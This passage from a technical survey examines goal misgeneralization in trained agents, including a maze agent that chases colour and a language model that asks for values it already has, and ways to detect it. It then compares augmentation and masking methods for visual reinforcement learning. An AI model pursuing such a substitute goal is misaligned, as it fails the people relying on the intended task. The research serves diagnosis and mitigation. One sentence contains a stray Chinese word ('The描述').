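Goal misgeneralization can occur without a misleading visual cue. In a grid game with apples, monsters and protective shields, Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. They also gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

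Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d).

p_agent averages over possible goals R, using how likely the path would be for something pursuing each one. The other probability averages over simple rules d that map what is directly in front of the agent to an action. η is the weight each goal or rule has in advance. If the reward is low and p_agent is larger than the other probability, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. In a test on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, paths to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and mostly random paths had 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so testers need simpler measures of competence there.

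### Color against shape

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. The agent seemed to have learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a perceptual problem in this experiment. The game shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. An agent that went to whichever object it could see, and otherwise chose at random, would reach the gem in

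0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 65%

of trials. The observed 89% is well above this, so the color preference was probably real, but the natural comparison is 65% and not 50%.

They then built a cleaner version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors, and trained over 1,000 agents. They scored competence and preference separately. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, while a random agent took about 96. Because a competent agent steps on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, they counted choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

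The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost competence.

The way a screen encodes color explains this. Yellow is full brightness in the red and green channels and none in blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel sees both objects equally brightly and may choose by shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between the two. How strongly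 an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

The choice of color channel doesn't explain every result. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned about shape too. Agents trained to find a red line should all have relied on the same channel, because the line is visible in only one. Yet when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

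The描述 "It prefers color to shape" therefore fit one test but predicted the next one poorly. Behavior in a single test is consistent with many goals, and the goal that a person finds natural may not correspond to anything the network computes. The tester has to vary the objects until the candidate goals predict different choices. Results from one agent also don't establish what its training method produces. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a tester who trains ten has a 98% chance of not seeing the behavior.

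### Editing the cheese out of a maze network

If behavior is ambiguous, looking inside the network may help. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the corner and the cheese diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so its reputation for going to that corner regardless of the cheese's location was only partly deserved.

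The network's choice between the cheese and the corner also depended on the maze. A simple statistical model using three distances, including the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to choose the cheese when it was nearby. Saying that the agent's goal is the corner is therefore too simple, even for this one network.

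Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels, about halfway through the network, that were active at the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the cheese's position, and the policy uses it. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often drew the agent to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

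They also recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the agent played. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, it acted just as it did when they hid the cheese, so the edit seems to have removed the agent's perception of the cheese at that location rather than its goal of reaching it. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek cheese more. So even a successful edit doesn't necessarily show whether it changed what the agent perceives or what it pursues.

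### A decision procedure

The experiments above suggest scoring general competence and intended success separately, both before and after the change.

1. Choose a measure of competence that doesn't depend on which object is the right one. It could be the share of episodes without a crash, or the number of steps to reach any object. Measure a random policy too, so that you know what no competence looks like.

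2. Score competence and success in the training scene. If either is low, the agent has not learned the task, and the change can't be to blame.

3. Make the change and score both again. Then repeat the test with the intended object hidden. If success stays the same, the agent was reaching the object by accident.

4. If competence has collapsed, look at the image at the agent's own resolution and train a second agent in the changed scene, as in the test protocol for control agents.

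5. If competence has survived but success has not, write down what the agent might be pursuing and build a scene in which the candidates lead to different places. A wrong goal should predict where the agent goes. "Not the coin" is not a goal.

6. Train the agent briefly with correct rewards in the changed scene. If it recovers much faster than a new agent learns, it probably had the necessary skills. This alone doesn't prove a wrong goal, because an encoder may also adapt quickly to new colors.

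7. Repeat the tests with other random seeds and plot each agent separately. If half the agents prefer one object and half the other, the average will suggest that none has a preference.

In a hypothetical test, one agent plays 200 episodes of a game like CoinRun in each condition. Competence is the share of episodes in which the character neither dies nor gets stuck, and success is the share in which it gets the coin.

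| Change | Competence, before → after | Success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Coin moved | 95% → 92% | 95% → 30% |
| Hazards recolored | 95% → 40% | 95% → 40% |

Moving the coin barely affects competence, which drops by 3 points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 8). But while the character survives 92% of episodes, it gets the coin in only 30%, or about a third of those it survives. Suppose it succeeds in 28% of episodes when the coin is invisible. The 2-point difference has an interval of −7 to 11, so there is no clear sign that seeing the coin matters. If the character runs to the right end in the 62% of episodes where it survives without getting the coin, "reach the end" fits its behavior well.

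When the hazards are recolored, success falls just as far as competence, and the character gets the coin every time it survives, so nothing here suggests a wrong goal. The agent probably no longer recognizes the hazards, and the tester should check whether the new colors are visible in the agent's input.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent trained on levels where the coin always lay next to the end wall runs to that wall and stops there. It may have mistaken the wall for the coin, or it may have learned to seek walls. Both explanations can predict the same action for every image, in which case no behavioral test could separate them. Examining the network's internals might separate them if the network has a feature that responds to coins but not to walls. The distinction often doesn't matter for choosing a remedy, because either agent needs training levels in which the coin and the wall are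 apart.

Langosco and colleagues tested a version of this case by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so reaching the wall was not the policy's goal. However, the value function predicted the most reward just before the wall, and across 950 images, its prediction did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so a tester who looked only at the value function would have named the wrong goal.

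Agents can also keep moving forward but no longer finish, as the KAGE-Bench agents did on red platforms. The benchmark rewards forward movement, so an agent that narrowly misses the success threshold is still pursuing the rewarded goal, only slightly less competently, even though it looks as if its goal has switched from "finish" to "move forward".

Sometimes one agent shows both failures. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them. This behavior reflects a wrongly learned goal. Occasionally the agent also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key symbols in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it has. This looks like a perceptual mistake made while pursuing the wrong goal.

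The competence measure can also be misleading, because an agent can finish an episode fairly quickly without seeing the object it reaches. When both objects were invisible, some of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent. They may have learned a good way to search a maze.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

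A wrong goal can survive training because the levels that would expose it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training can stop once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse.

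Their alternative trains on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level θ and the return of the current policy π:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

A second program, the adversary, picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to keep this worst-case regret low. For the mouse that ignores the cheese, the adversary would pick only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the loss could be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return is also within ε of the best on any mix of these levels.

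They tested this in three maze tasks, one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese on a dish, and one with keys and chests. The share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random, needed a share of about 10% to succeed in the corner and key tasks and 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest method edits high-regret levels to make similar ones and is given the best possible return for each level. It succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero.

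An agent's designer rarely knows the best possible return. When the same method estimated it from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key task. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was misleading. Also, if no training level separates the goals, the adversary can't select such a level unless its edits can create one.

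The method also needs correct rewards in those levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalizes to the correct goal when it keeps learning on levels with the coin moved, even without reward information there. The maze results are of little use for understanding perceptual failures, because the agents received a clean grid with a separate layer for each kind of object. The proof also assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, and its guarantee can weaken when part of the level is hidden, such as a line that disappears when the image is shrunk.

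### One cause or two?

Both failures arguably have the same origin. Several policies can earn the same reward in training, and gradient descent finds one of them, whether or not it is the one the designer meant. For example, a policy that detects yellow lines through the red channel and one that uses the green channel do equally well in training. When shown a green line, one may have a perceptual failure and the other may not. When shown a green line next to a yellow gem, they seem to have different goals. On this view, perceptual failures and wrongly learned goals come from the same gap in the training data, and more varied training should reduce both. The results with 2% of coins moved and with 100-step episodes support this.

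One argument for separate remedies is that making an agent more competent doesn't correct its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its world and a learned model of reward. A better world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will plan more competently toward the wrong goal. This can be worse than doing nothing, as it was for the agent with the misleading partner, which would have lost less by standing still.

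The common cause seems to explain how most of these failures arise, but it doesn't tell a designer which data to add. Recoloring hazards at random could help an agent that no longer recognizes them, but it wouldn't help an agent that runs past the coin, because the coin would still be at the end of every level. That agent needs levels where the coin is away from the end and only the coin gives a reward. The wrong kind of variety can even remove the intended goal. If a designer wants the agent to find yellow objects of any shape, recoloring them at random while keeping the reward teaches it to ignore color, the property that defines the goal.

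## Varying the training images: augmentation and diverse backgrounds

If an agent relies on a background because the background never changed during training, the obvious remedy is to vary it. Data augmentation varies stored images by cropping or recoloring them, while keeping the recorded action and reward. A designer who controls the simulator or the room can also collect experience with many different backgrounds.

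### Random cropping

Two algorithms from 2020 made cropping standard. RAD, by Laskin, Lee and colleagues, trains on a randomly cropped copy of each image. DrQ, by Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, shifts each image by up to four pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible versions, and averages over more than one of them.

Both train a value function Q(x, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in image x. Its target y is the reward plus the discounted value V of the next image x′. If f(x, v) is image x after a random crop v, then in the form that Stone and colleagues used,

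y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ V(f(x′, vₖ))

loss = ( y − (1/M) Σₘ Q(f(x, vₘ), a) )².

DrQ sets K and M to 2, and setting both to 1 gives RAD. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network estimates values of 80 and 84 for two crops of the next image. The averaged target is 1 + 0.99 × 82 = 82.18, while a single crop would give 80.2 or 84.16. If the errors on the two crops are independent, averaging halves the error variance.

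On six clean DeepMind Control tasks, cropping raised SAC's average score from 265 to 836 with one crop and 808 with two, so the gain did not come from averaging over two crops. Cropping probably helps because a network trained on the same situation at many screen positions can't fit its values to exact pixels, and so learns more from limited experience.

But a crop moves the body and the background together. The sky keeps its color and texture, and a timer stays readable unless the crop cuts it off. This is why the same agents trained with cropping lost half their score when a faint video appeared in the sky.

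### Why stronger changes upset value learning

To make an agent ignore the background, the alteration has to change it. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with new random weights, which changes colors and textures but mostly keeps outlines. Random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph b:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αb, usually with α = 0.5.

The target y includes the network's own estimate of the next image's value, which can change with the overlay. Suppose the true value is 80, but the network estimates 50 under one overlay and 95 under another. The same experience then produces targets of 50.5 and 95.05. The network trains on these inaccurate targets, and its new estimates carry the errors into later targets. The policy also shifts toward actions that the value function overrates.

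Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Training of Generalizable Visuomotor Policies via Control-Aware Augmentation*, measured the effect of overlay augmentation on Hansen and Wang's benchmark. The agent transferred better to unseen backgrounds but learned the task less well. Its return on unseen backgrounds rose from 319 to 431 in the easier setting and from 105 to 257 in the harder one, while its return in the training scene fell from 628 to 468.

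They also trained an agent with the same overlay to copy an expert that could read the simulator's state, and the agent reached 827 in the training scene. Its targets were the expert's actions, which an overlay can't disturb. This fits the explanation above, although the expert's better information may account for part of the gain.

### Keeping the target clean

SODA, SVEA and SADA all use strong augmentation but compute their targets from images without it. ("Clean" here includes images with a small crop or shift.)

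SODA is Hansen and Wang's method, the one that scored 955 in the opening walker example. It trains the policy and value function on clean images only, and adds a separate loss for the encoder. The encoder and a small extra network turn the altered image x̃ into a vector z(x̃), and a slowly updated copy turns the clean image x into z_slow(x). After scaling both vectors to length 1, the loss is

‖ z(x̃) − z_slow(x) ‖².

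This loss trains only the branch with the altered image. The value targets stay stable, but the loss weights all differences between the vectors equally, and a small remaining difference could still change the action.

SVEA, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), brings altered images into the value loss, but only on the side of the prediction:

y = r + γ V_slow(x′)

loss = ½ (Q(x, a) − y)² + ½ (Q(x̃, a) − y)².

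In the example, both predictions now have the target 1 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.2. An overlay can still cause a wrong prediction, but training on the loss corrects the error instead of carrying it into the targets. The policy trains only on clean images and relies on the shared encoder to represent altered images the same way.

That dependence limits SVEA mainly to changes in appearance, as Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) argued in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. A rotated image, for instance, may never produce the same encoder output as the original. Their method, SADA, keeps SVEA's clean value target and also trains the policy on altered images. The policy π chooses an action from x̃, and the value function judges it from x, so training raises

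Q(x, π(x̃)).

The policy has to cope with the altered image, while the judgment of its action comes from a clean one.

### Results on unseen colors and videos

In *PQDA* (2026), Zhou, Wu and Tan compared some of these methods with their own. The table shows average returns over five DeepMind Control tasks for agents trained in one unaltered scene. SAC, SODA, SVEA and SMG predate 2025, so their rows provide historical context. SMG, by Zhang and colleagues, models foreground and background separately.

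| Method | Strongly changed colors | Video background | Video background, floor and shadow removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 314 | 267 | 116 |
| SODA | 512 | 578 | 271 |
| SVEA | 646 | 686 | 426 |
| SMG | 697 | 801 | 749 |
| PQDA | 821 | 831 | 754 |

PQDA first separates foreground from background. A statistical model learns which colors each pixel usually has, and pixels that don't fit count as foreground. PQDA then randomly changes the foreground's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and replaces the background with a photograph. On the hardest videos it only ties with SMG, and in the running task it does worse, scoring 185 against SMG's 303. Its clear advantage is with new colors, which its foreground recoloring imitates.

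PQDA also adds the loss

(Q(x, a) − Q(x̃, a′))²,

where a is the stored action and a′ is what the current policy would do in the altered image. Zhou and colleagues argue that stored actions go out of date, and they give a bound on the difference between the two values that shrinks with the size of the alteration. The bound can't hold for arbitrary stored actions, though. With no alteration at all it would be zero, yet a poor old action and a good new one should still have different values. The loss therefore pushes some values together that ought to differ. The good scores may owe more to the augmentation, and the table tests both changes at once.

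*VIGOR*, from October 2026, applies the clean-target idea to agents that plan with a learned world model. The model predicts the encoder's next output from its current output and an action, then uses each prediction as the input for the next, so a bad encoding of the first image can ruin the whole plan.

*VIGOR* shifts every image slightly and splits each training batch in half. In one half, the image from which the model starts its predictions also gets an overlay. The model rolls forward from there, and at each step h its prediction ẑ has to match the encoding of the real, lightly shifted image:

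‖ ẑ_{t+h} − z^w_{t+h} ‖².

A second loss, adapted from SODA, keeps the encodings of lightly and strongly altered versions of the same image close together. It applies at every step, not only the first.

*VIGOR* averaged 778 across six DeepMind Control tasks and seven kinds of visual change, compared with 599 for the unmodified planner, 726 for SVEA and 752 for SRM, which removes random frequencies from training images. On four robot manipulation tasks, *VIGOR* averaged 132 and SRM averaged 92. This 44% lead is uncertain because averaging only the middle half of the results gives 59 and 51, with overlapping confidence intervals.

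In ablations on two tasks per benchmark, altering every image again hurt performance. Using the overlay alone on every image reduced the control score to 48% of the full method's, while using only small shifts reduced it to 83%. On the manipulation tasks, overlays alone did better than shifts alone, at 62% and 47%. *VIGOR* also worked well on three tasks with random convolution or frequency masking in place of the overlay, so it doesn't depend on one particular alteration. But all of these alterations leave the body in the same place on the screen, and rotating the camera still caused problems.

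### How many backgrounds are enough?

The paired tests in KAGE-Bench measure the effect of making the training scene more varied. Each row in the table averages results from ten PPO agents.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3% |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6% |
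| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3% |
| Black | Purple, lime, indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| Red, green, blue | Purple, lime, indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8% |

The large difference between training on black and training on one image may partly reflect the tests, since one uses 128 images and the other a single new one. A photograph also puts many colors and edges behind the character, so even one image provides some variety. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they use the same test backgrounds. Training on three colors instead of black raised test success from 0.01 to 0.65.

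Black may be an especially bad training background because black pixels are inputs of zero. In the linear model of Song and colleagues, a weight whose input is always zero never changes during training, so a new background color is multiplied by the weight's random initial value. The argument applies only loosely to image networks, because they use the same filters on the background and the character.

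Training on three images instead of one closed the gap, but success on the new image fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The 0.78 has a standard error of 0.13, and the agents trained on three images also did worse in training, probably because a few runs never learned the game. When Cherepanov and colleagues repeated the two tests with a skeleton as the character, success on the new image rose from 0.89 to 0.98. After training on three images, the return fell by only 9 points on the new image, compared with 168 after training on one. Training on three images seems to help, but a gap of zero doesn't by itself show that an agent plays better.

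Augmentation can partly make up for backgrounds missing from the training images. PPO agents trained on a black background, with colored rectangles pasted over their images, had an average return of −304 when tested on a background of random noise, compared with −1,979 for plain PPO.

Three backgrounds may not be enough for a robot. Stone and colleagues trained agents in the Distracting Control Suite on up to 60 background videos, and scores on unseen videos leveled off as they added more. Those backgrounds move and often show through the floor, so they are harder to tell apart from the robot's body than a still picture is from a platform character. Training was also much shorter, at 500,000 steps instead of 25 million. Scores on the training videos fell as the set grew, so the plateau may be partly due to agents not learning the task well enough to transfer it, and longer training might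 raise it.

The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. Agents trained with moving videos scored higher than agents that saw one still frame per episode, perhaps because they saw more distinct images. Varying object colors during training gave almost no improvement.

### Which changes are harmless?

The main limit of augmentation is that the designer has to know in advance which changes to an image leave the correct action or value the same. Augmentation assumes this is true of every altered image, and when the assumption is false, it teaches the agent something wrong.

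Suppose an arm must touch a red disc and avoid a blue one, and the discs swap sides at random. Reaching left is worth 1 if the red disc is on the left and 0 if it isn't. If random recoloring makes it impossible to tell which disc was red, the estimate with the lowest squared error is 0.5 for both sides, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

Position can matter in the same way, and it probably did in KAGE-Bench, where PPO never learned the game from randomly cropped and resized images. So cropping, which helped so much on the DeepMind tasks, can hurt on others.

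A designer can check for this before training the agent. The designer collects images of the two discs, labels each image with the side of the red disc, and applies the planned alteration. They then train a small classifier to predict the side from the altered images, and test it on altered images of new scenes. If the classifier gets 99% right on clean images and 50% on altered ones, the alteration destroys the information the task needs. A result of 90% on altered images would suggest that the alteration hides the answer in about a fifth of them, since guessing gets half of those right. The classifier needs enough training data, or a low score may only mean that it learned badly.

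The trained agent needs its own test before deployment, because it may ignore color even when the images still contain it. The test swaps the colors of the discs in otherwise identical clean scenes and checks whether the arm switches sides. The same test on an agent trained without the alteration provides a comparison. If that agent touches the red disc in 96 of 100 trials and the augmented agent does so in 52, the 95% interval for the augmented agent is about 42% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The augmented agent could still pass every test with a new background if those tests count touching any disc as a success, because it reaches a disc each time.

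## Removing irrelevant pixels with masks, segmentation and attention

Augmentation leaves the irrelevant pixels in the image and relies on the encoder to ignore them. A more direct remedy is to hide them, for example by multiplying each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. The hard part is deciding which pixels to hide. A method can base this decision on the reward, the agent's own saliency maps, a segmentation model trained on other images, or a person's labels of what matters. It can also limit how much of the image the policy sees and let training determine which parts to show.

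### Learning a mask from the reward

Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2023), in *MaDi*, put a small network, the Masker, in front of SAC's encoder. The Masker M looks at each frame x and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The encoder f then receives the product,

f( x ⊙ M(x) ),

so a pixel with a mask value near 0 turns almost black. The Masker adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the agent.

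The Masker has no loss of its own and trains on the value function's error. As in SVEA, each training batch contains every image twice, once clean and once blended with a random photograph. If the Masker hides pixels the value function needs, the error rises, and training makes those pixels visible again. The blended photographs push the Masker to hide irrelevant pixels.

A single background pixel shows how this works. Suppose the predicted value is c + w·m·b, where b is the pixel's brightness, m its mask value and w the weight the network gives it, and the correct value is y. Without augmentation, b is always 1 in a fixed scene. The error is then zero whenever c + wm = y, so training has no reason to prefer one m over another. If augmentation makes b vary around 0 with variance σ², the expected squared error is

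(c − y)² + w²m²σ²,

which is lowest when c = y and wm = 0. Training can get there by hiding the pixel (m = 0) or by ignoring it (w = 0).

The results fit this account. Grooten and colleagues trained agents in unaltered scenes and tested them on six DeepMind Control tasks with unseen videos and no visible floor. Without augmentation, SAC averaged 175, and adding the Masker raised this only to 183. With photographs as augmentation, SVEA averaged 481, and adding the Masker raised this to 664. Replacing the photographs with random convolution reduced the Masker's score to 156. It is therefore a little misleading to say the mask is "learned from reward alone", because what the Masker treats as irrelevant also depends on the designer's choice of augmentation.

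Their definition of a distraction also doesn't support their conclusion that a mask can safely hide all distracting pixels. They call a pixel a distraction if changing it alone never affects the optimal policy or value. Suppose the arm's target is a disc of 100 pixels. Recoloring any one of them leaves the best action unchanged, so each counts as a distraction, but hiding all 100 removes the target.

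Grooten and colleagues also trained a real robot arm, with a camera at its tip, to approach a red circle on a monitor, then tested it with videos playing behind the circle. Near the end of an episode, the agent with the Masker received a reward of 0.74 per step, compared with 0.47 for SVEA. Without videos, the two had received 1.95 and 1.18. The Masker agent therefore did better in both conditions, but the videos reduced both agents' reward by about 60%. The researchers had chosen videos without strong reds, so the test doesn't show whether the mask can distinguish the target from another red object.

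### Training on the agent's own saliency

SGQN, which Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Look where you look!*, gets its mask from the value function. It computes how strongly each pixel influences the value Q(x, a), then keeps only the top few percent. In the experiments of Grooten and colleagues, this was 5% for tasks with large bodies and 2% for tasks with small ones. Call the resulting map of zeros and ones S. The first of two extra losses is

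( Q(x, a) − Q(x ⊙ S, a) )²,

which trains the value function to give the same answer when it sees only the salient pixels. For the second, the encoder receives an augmented image x̃, and an extra network uses its output to predict the map of the clean image:

cross-entropy( Ŝ(x̃, a), S ).

The encoder can do this well only if it finds the important pixels despite the augmentation. SGQN's map affects the policy only by shaping the encoder, whereas MaDi masks the images that the policy receives.

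On five tasks with the hard videos, SAC averaged 126. The first loss alone raised this to 362, the second alone to 375, and both together to 747. The combined gain of 621 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 485. Bertoin and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop in which the first loss sharpens the maps, sharper maps make better training labels, and better features sharpen the maps further.

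Bertoin and colleagues note that the method assumes reasonably good initial maps. If an early map highlights a timer, the first loss makes the value function rely on the timer and the second trains the encoder to detect it, so the error could reinforce itself. This worry is realistic because Beylier and colleagues found that attention in Pong went first to the displayed scores.

### Using a pretrained segmenter

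A segmentation model already knows where objects end, so the designer only has to indicate which objects matter. Wang, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning with Segment Anything Model*, built their method, SAM-G, on the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM outlines an object when a user marks a point on it. SAM-G places those points automatically:

1. A person supplies one training image with a mask of the relevant objects, and marks three points on each object.

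2. SAM and DINOv2, another pretrained image network, convert the image into features. SAM-G stores the features at the marked points, along with a summary of each whole object.

3. In every new image, it finds the places that most resemble the stored features and gives them to SAM as points on the object. The place least like the object's summary becomes a point outside it.

4. SAM draws a mask. SAM-G refines it twice, each time adding an outside point where the area around the mask looks least like the object.

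5. The agent receives the masked image, in training as well as in testing.

The reinforcement learning loss doesn't change. SAM proposes three masks, and SAM-G combines them as

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + (1 − w₁ − w₂)M₃.

It fits the two weights to the labeled image in about ten seconds and leaves the rest of SAM as it is.

With the hard videos, SAM-G averaged a score of 770 over eight tasks, 44% more than PIE-G, an agent whose encoder was pretrained on photographs. When colors changed instead, the benefit of segmentation depended on the agent. In the walking task, it raised the score of DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, from 168 to 805, but PIE-G's only from 884 to 895. Each average comes from three training runs.

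OCCAM (2025) applies object masks to Atari games, blanking the background and keeping the regions that contain objects. In Pong, however, the mask keeps the opponent's paddle because it is an object, so the agent can still copy the paddle's height. Hiding the background also can't explain why object-centric agents withstood recoloring in the tests of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, because objects keep their new colors inside the mask. To protect against recoloring, the mask has to replace objects with plain shapes or outlines.

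### Limiting what the policy may see

None of these methods puts a price on showing a pixel. InfoGating, from Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, does. A network g outputs a mask, and random noise n replaces whatever the mask hides:

x_g = g(x) ⊙ x + (1 − g(x)) ⊙ n

loss = L_task( f(x_g) ) + λ ‖g(x)‖₁.

The last term adds up the mask values, so each fully visible pixel adds λ to the loss. L_task can be a value error, an imitation loss, or the error in predicting which actions led from one image to another (explained in the section on filtering out what the agent cannot control).

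Tomar and colleagues tested the action-prediction version on recordings of the running cheetah with distractors in the image. They trained the encoder first, then a policy that copies the recorded actions. With recordings of an expert, the learned gate raised the average return over three levels of distraction from 25 to 106, which is still very poor out of 1,000. Random masks gave 11, so the gain depended on which pixels the gate hid. With recordings of a mediocre agent and the strongest distractors, the learned gate scored 3, compared with 11 for the ungated version.

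A per-pixel penalty also favors compact cues, whether or not they are relevant to the task. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.0001 per visible pixel and the robot arm covers 600 pixels. A television in the background plays a clip that restarts with every episode, and a 10-pixel corner of the screen is enough to identify the current frame. Showing the arm adds a penalty of 0.06, while showing the corner adds 0.001. The gate will hide the arm and keep the corner unless the arm reduces the task loss by at least 0.059 more than the corner does.

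Tomar and colleagues also describe an adversarial version, in which the gate is trained to make the task unsolvable while hiding as little as possible, and the encoder learns from what remains. This might suit the television example better, since covering the corner forces the encoder to use the arm. Their experiments focus on the cooperative version.

In 2020, Tang, Nguyen and Ha instead set a hard limit on what the controller receives. Their agent cuts the image into small overlapping patches, ranks them with self-attention, and gives the controller only the positions of the top ten. Because selecting the top ten isn't differentiable, they trained the agent with an evolutionary search instead of gradient descent. The controller never receives the patches' contents, so a color or texture can affect its actions only by changing which patches rank highest. A conspicuous distractor can still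 hurt performance by taking up several of the ten places.

### Splitting the encoding instead of the image

A mask can't separate an object's position from its color, since the same pixels show both. T2RD, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, therefore splits the encoder's output into two vectors of 100 numbers. The first, u, should hold what is relevant to the task, and the second, v, everything else. Only u goes to the policy. With a tilde for vectors from an augmented image, the three losses are

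‖ũ − u‖²

‖z − d(ũ, v)‖²

‖P(ũ, a) − u′‖².

The first makes u the same for the clean and altered images. In the second, a decoder d has to rebuild z, the encoder's full output for the clean image, from the clean image's v and the altered image's u, written ũ. Any trace of the alteration in ũ makes this harder. In the third, a network P predicts the next image's u from ũ and the action.

The third loss is meant to remove task-irrelevant content, and Wang, Lin and colleagues give the agent's shadow as an example. But a shadow is about as predictable as the body that casts it, so this loss gives the encoder no reason to drop it. A television clip that plays in a fixed order is predictable too. Of the losses that train the encoder, only the SAC losses depend on reward.

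T2RD's scores also depend heavily on its augmentation, which randomly picks either a photograph overlay or a random convolution for each batch. With the hard videos, T2RD scored 833 on spinning an object with this mixture, but only 464 with overlays alone. On swinging up a pole, it scored 725 with the mixture and 519 with overlays alone. The mixture also raised SVEA's scores, from 335 to 650 on spinning an object and from 393 to 592 on swinging up a pole. Giving SVEA the mixture too removes about 60% of T2RD's lead in each task. The remaining leads of 183 and 133 points are better evidence for splitting the encoding.

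Their comparison also includes ViSaRL, which learns from saliency maps that people made. On the four tasks with results for both methods, it averaged 748 with the easier videos, compared with 820 for SVEA, which needs no human labels. Human judgments of relevance therefore gave no clear advantage here. (Human gaze can also guide imitation, as the section on causal confusion explains.)

### Comparing scores on the same tasks

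Three of these papers test agents on the same five DeepMind Control tasks with the hard videos. The table shows averages calculated from their per-task results. SAM-G is missing because its average covers eight tasks.

| Method | In Bertoin and colleagues | In Grooten and colleagues | In Wang, Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 125 | 148 | not tested |
| SODA | 430 | 166 | 428 |
| SVEA | 468 | 461 | 470 |
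| SGQN | 748 | 611 | 748 |
| MaDi | not tested | 632 | not tested |
| T2RD | not tested | not tested | 703 |

T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 combinations of task and visual change, but its average on the hard videos was lower than SGQN's. The two were nearly equal on the easier videos, at 900 and 897. T2RD did clearly better when colors were changed, averaging 924 compared with SGQN's 845. This makes sense for a method that tries to separate an object from its appearance.

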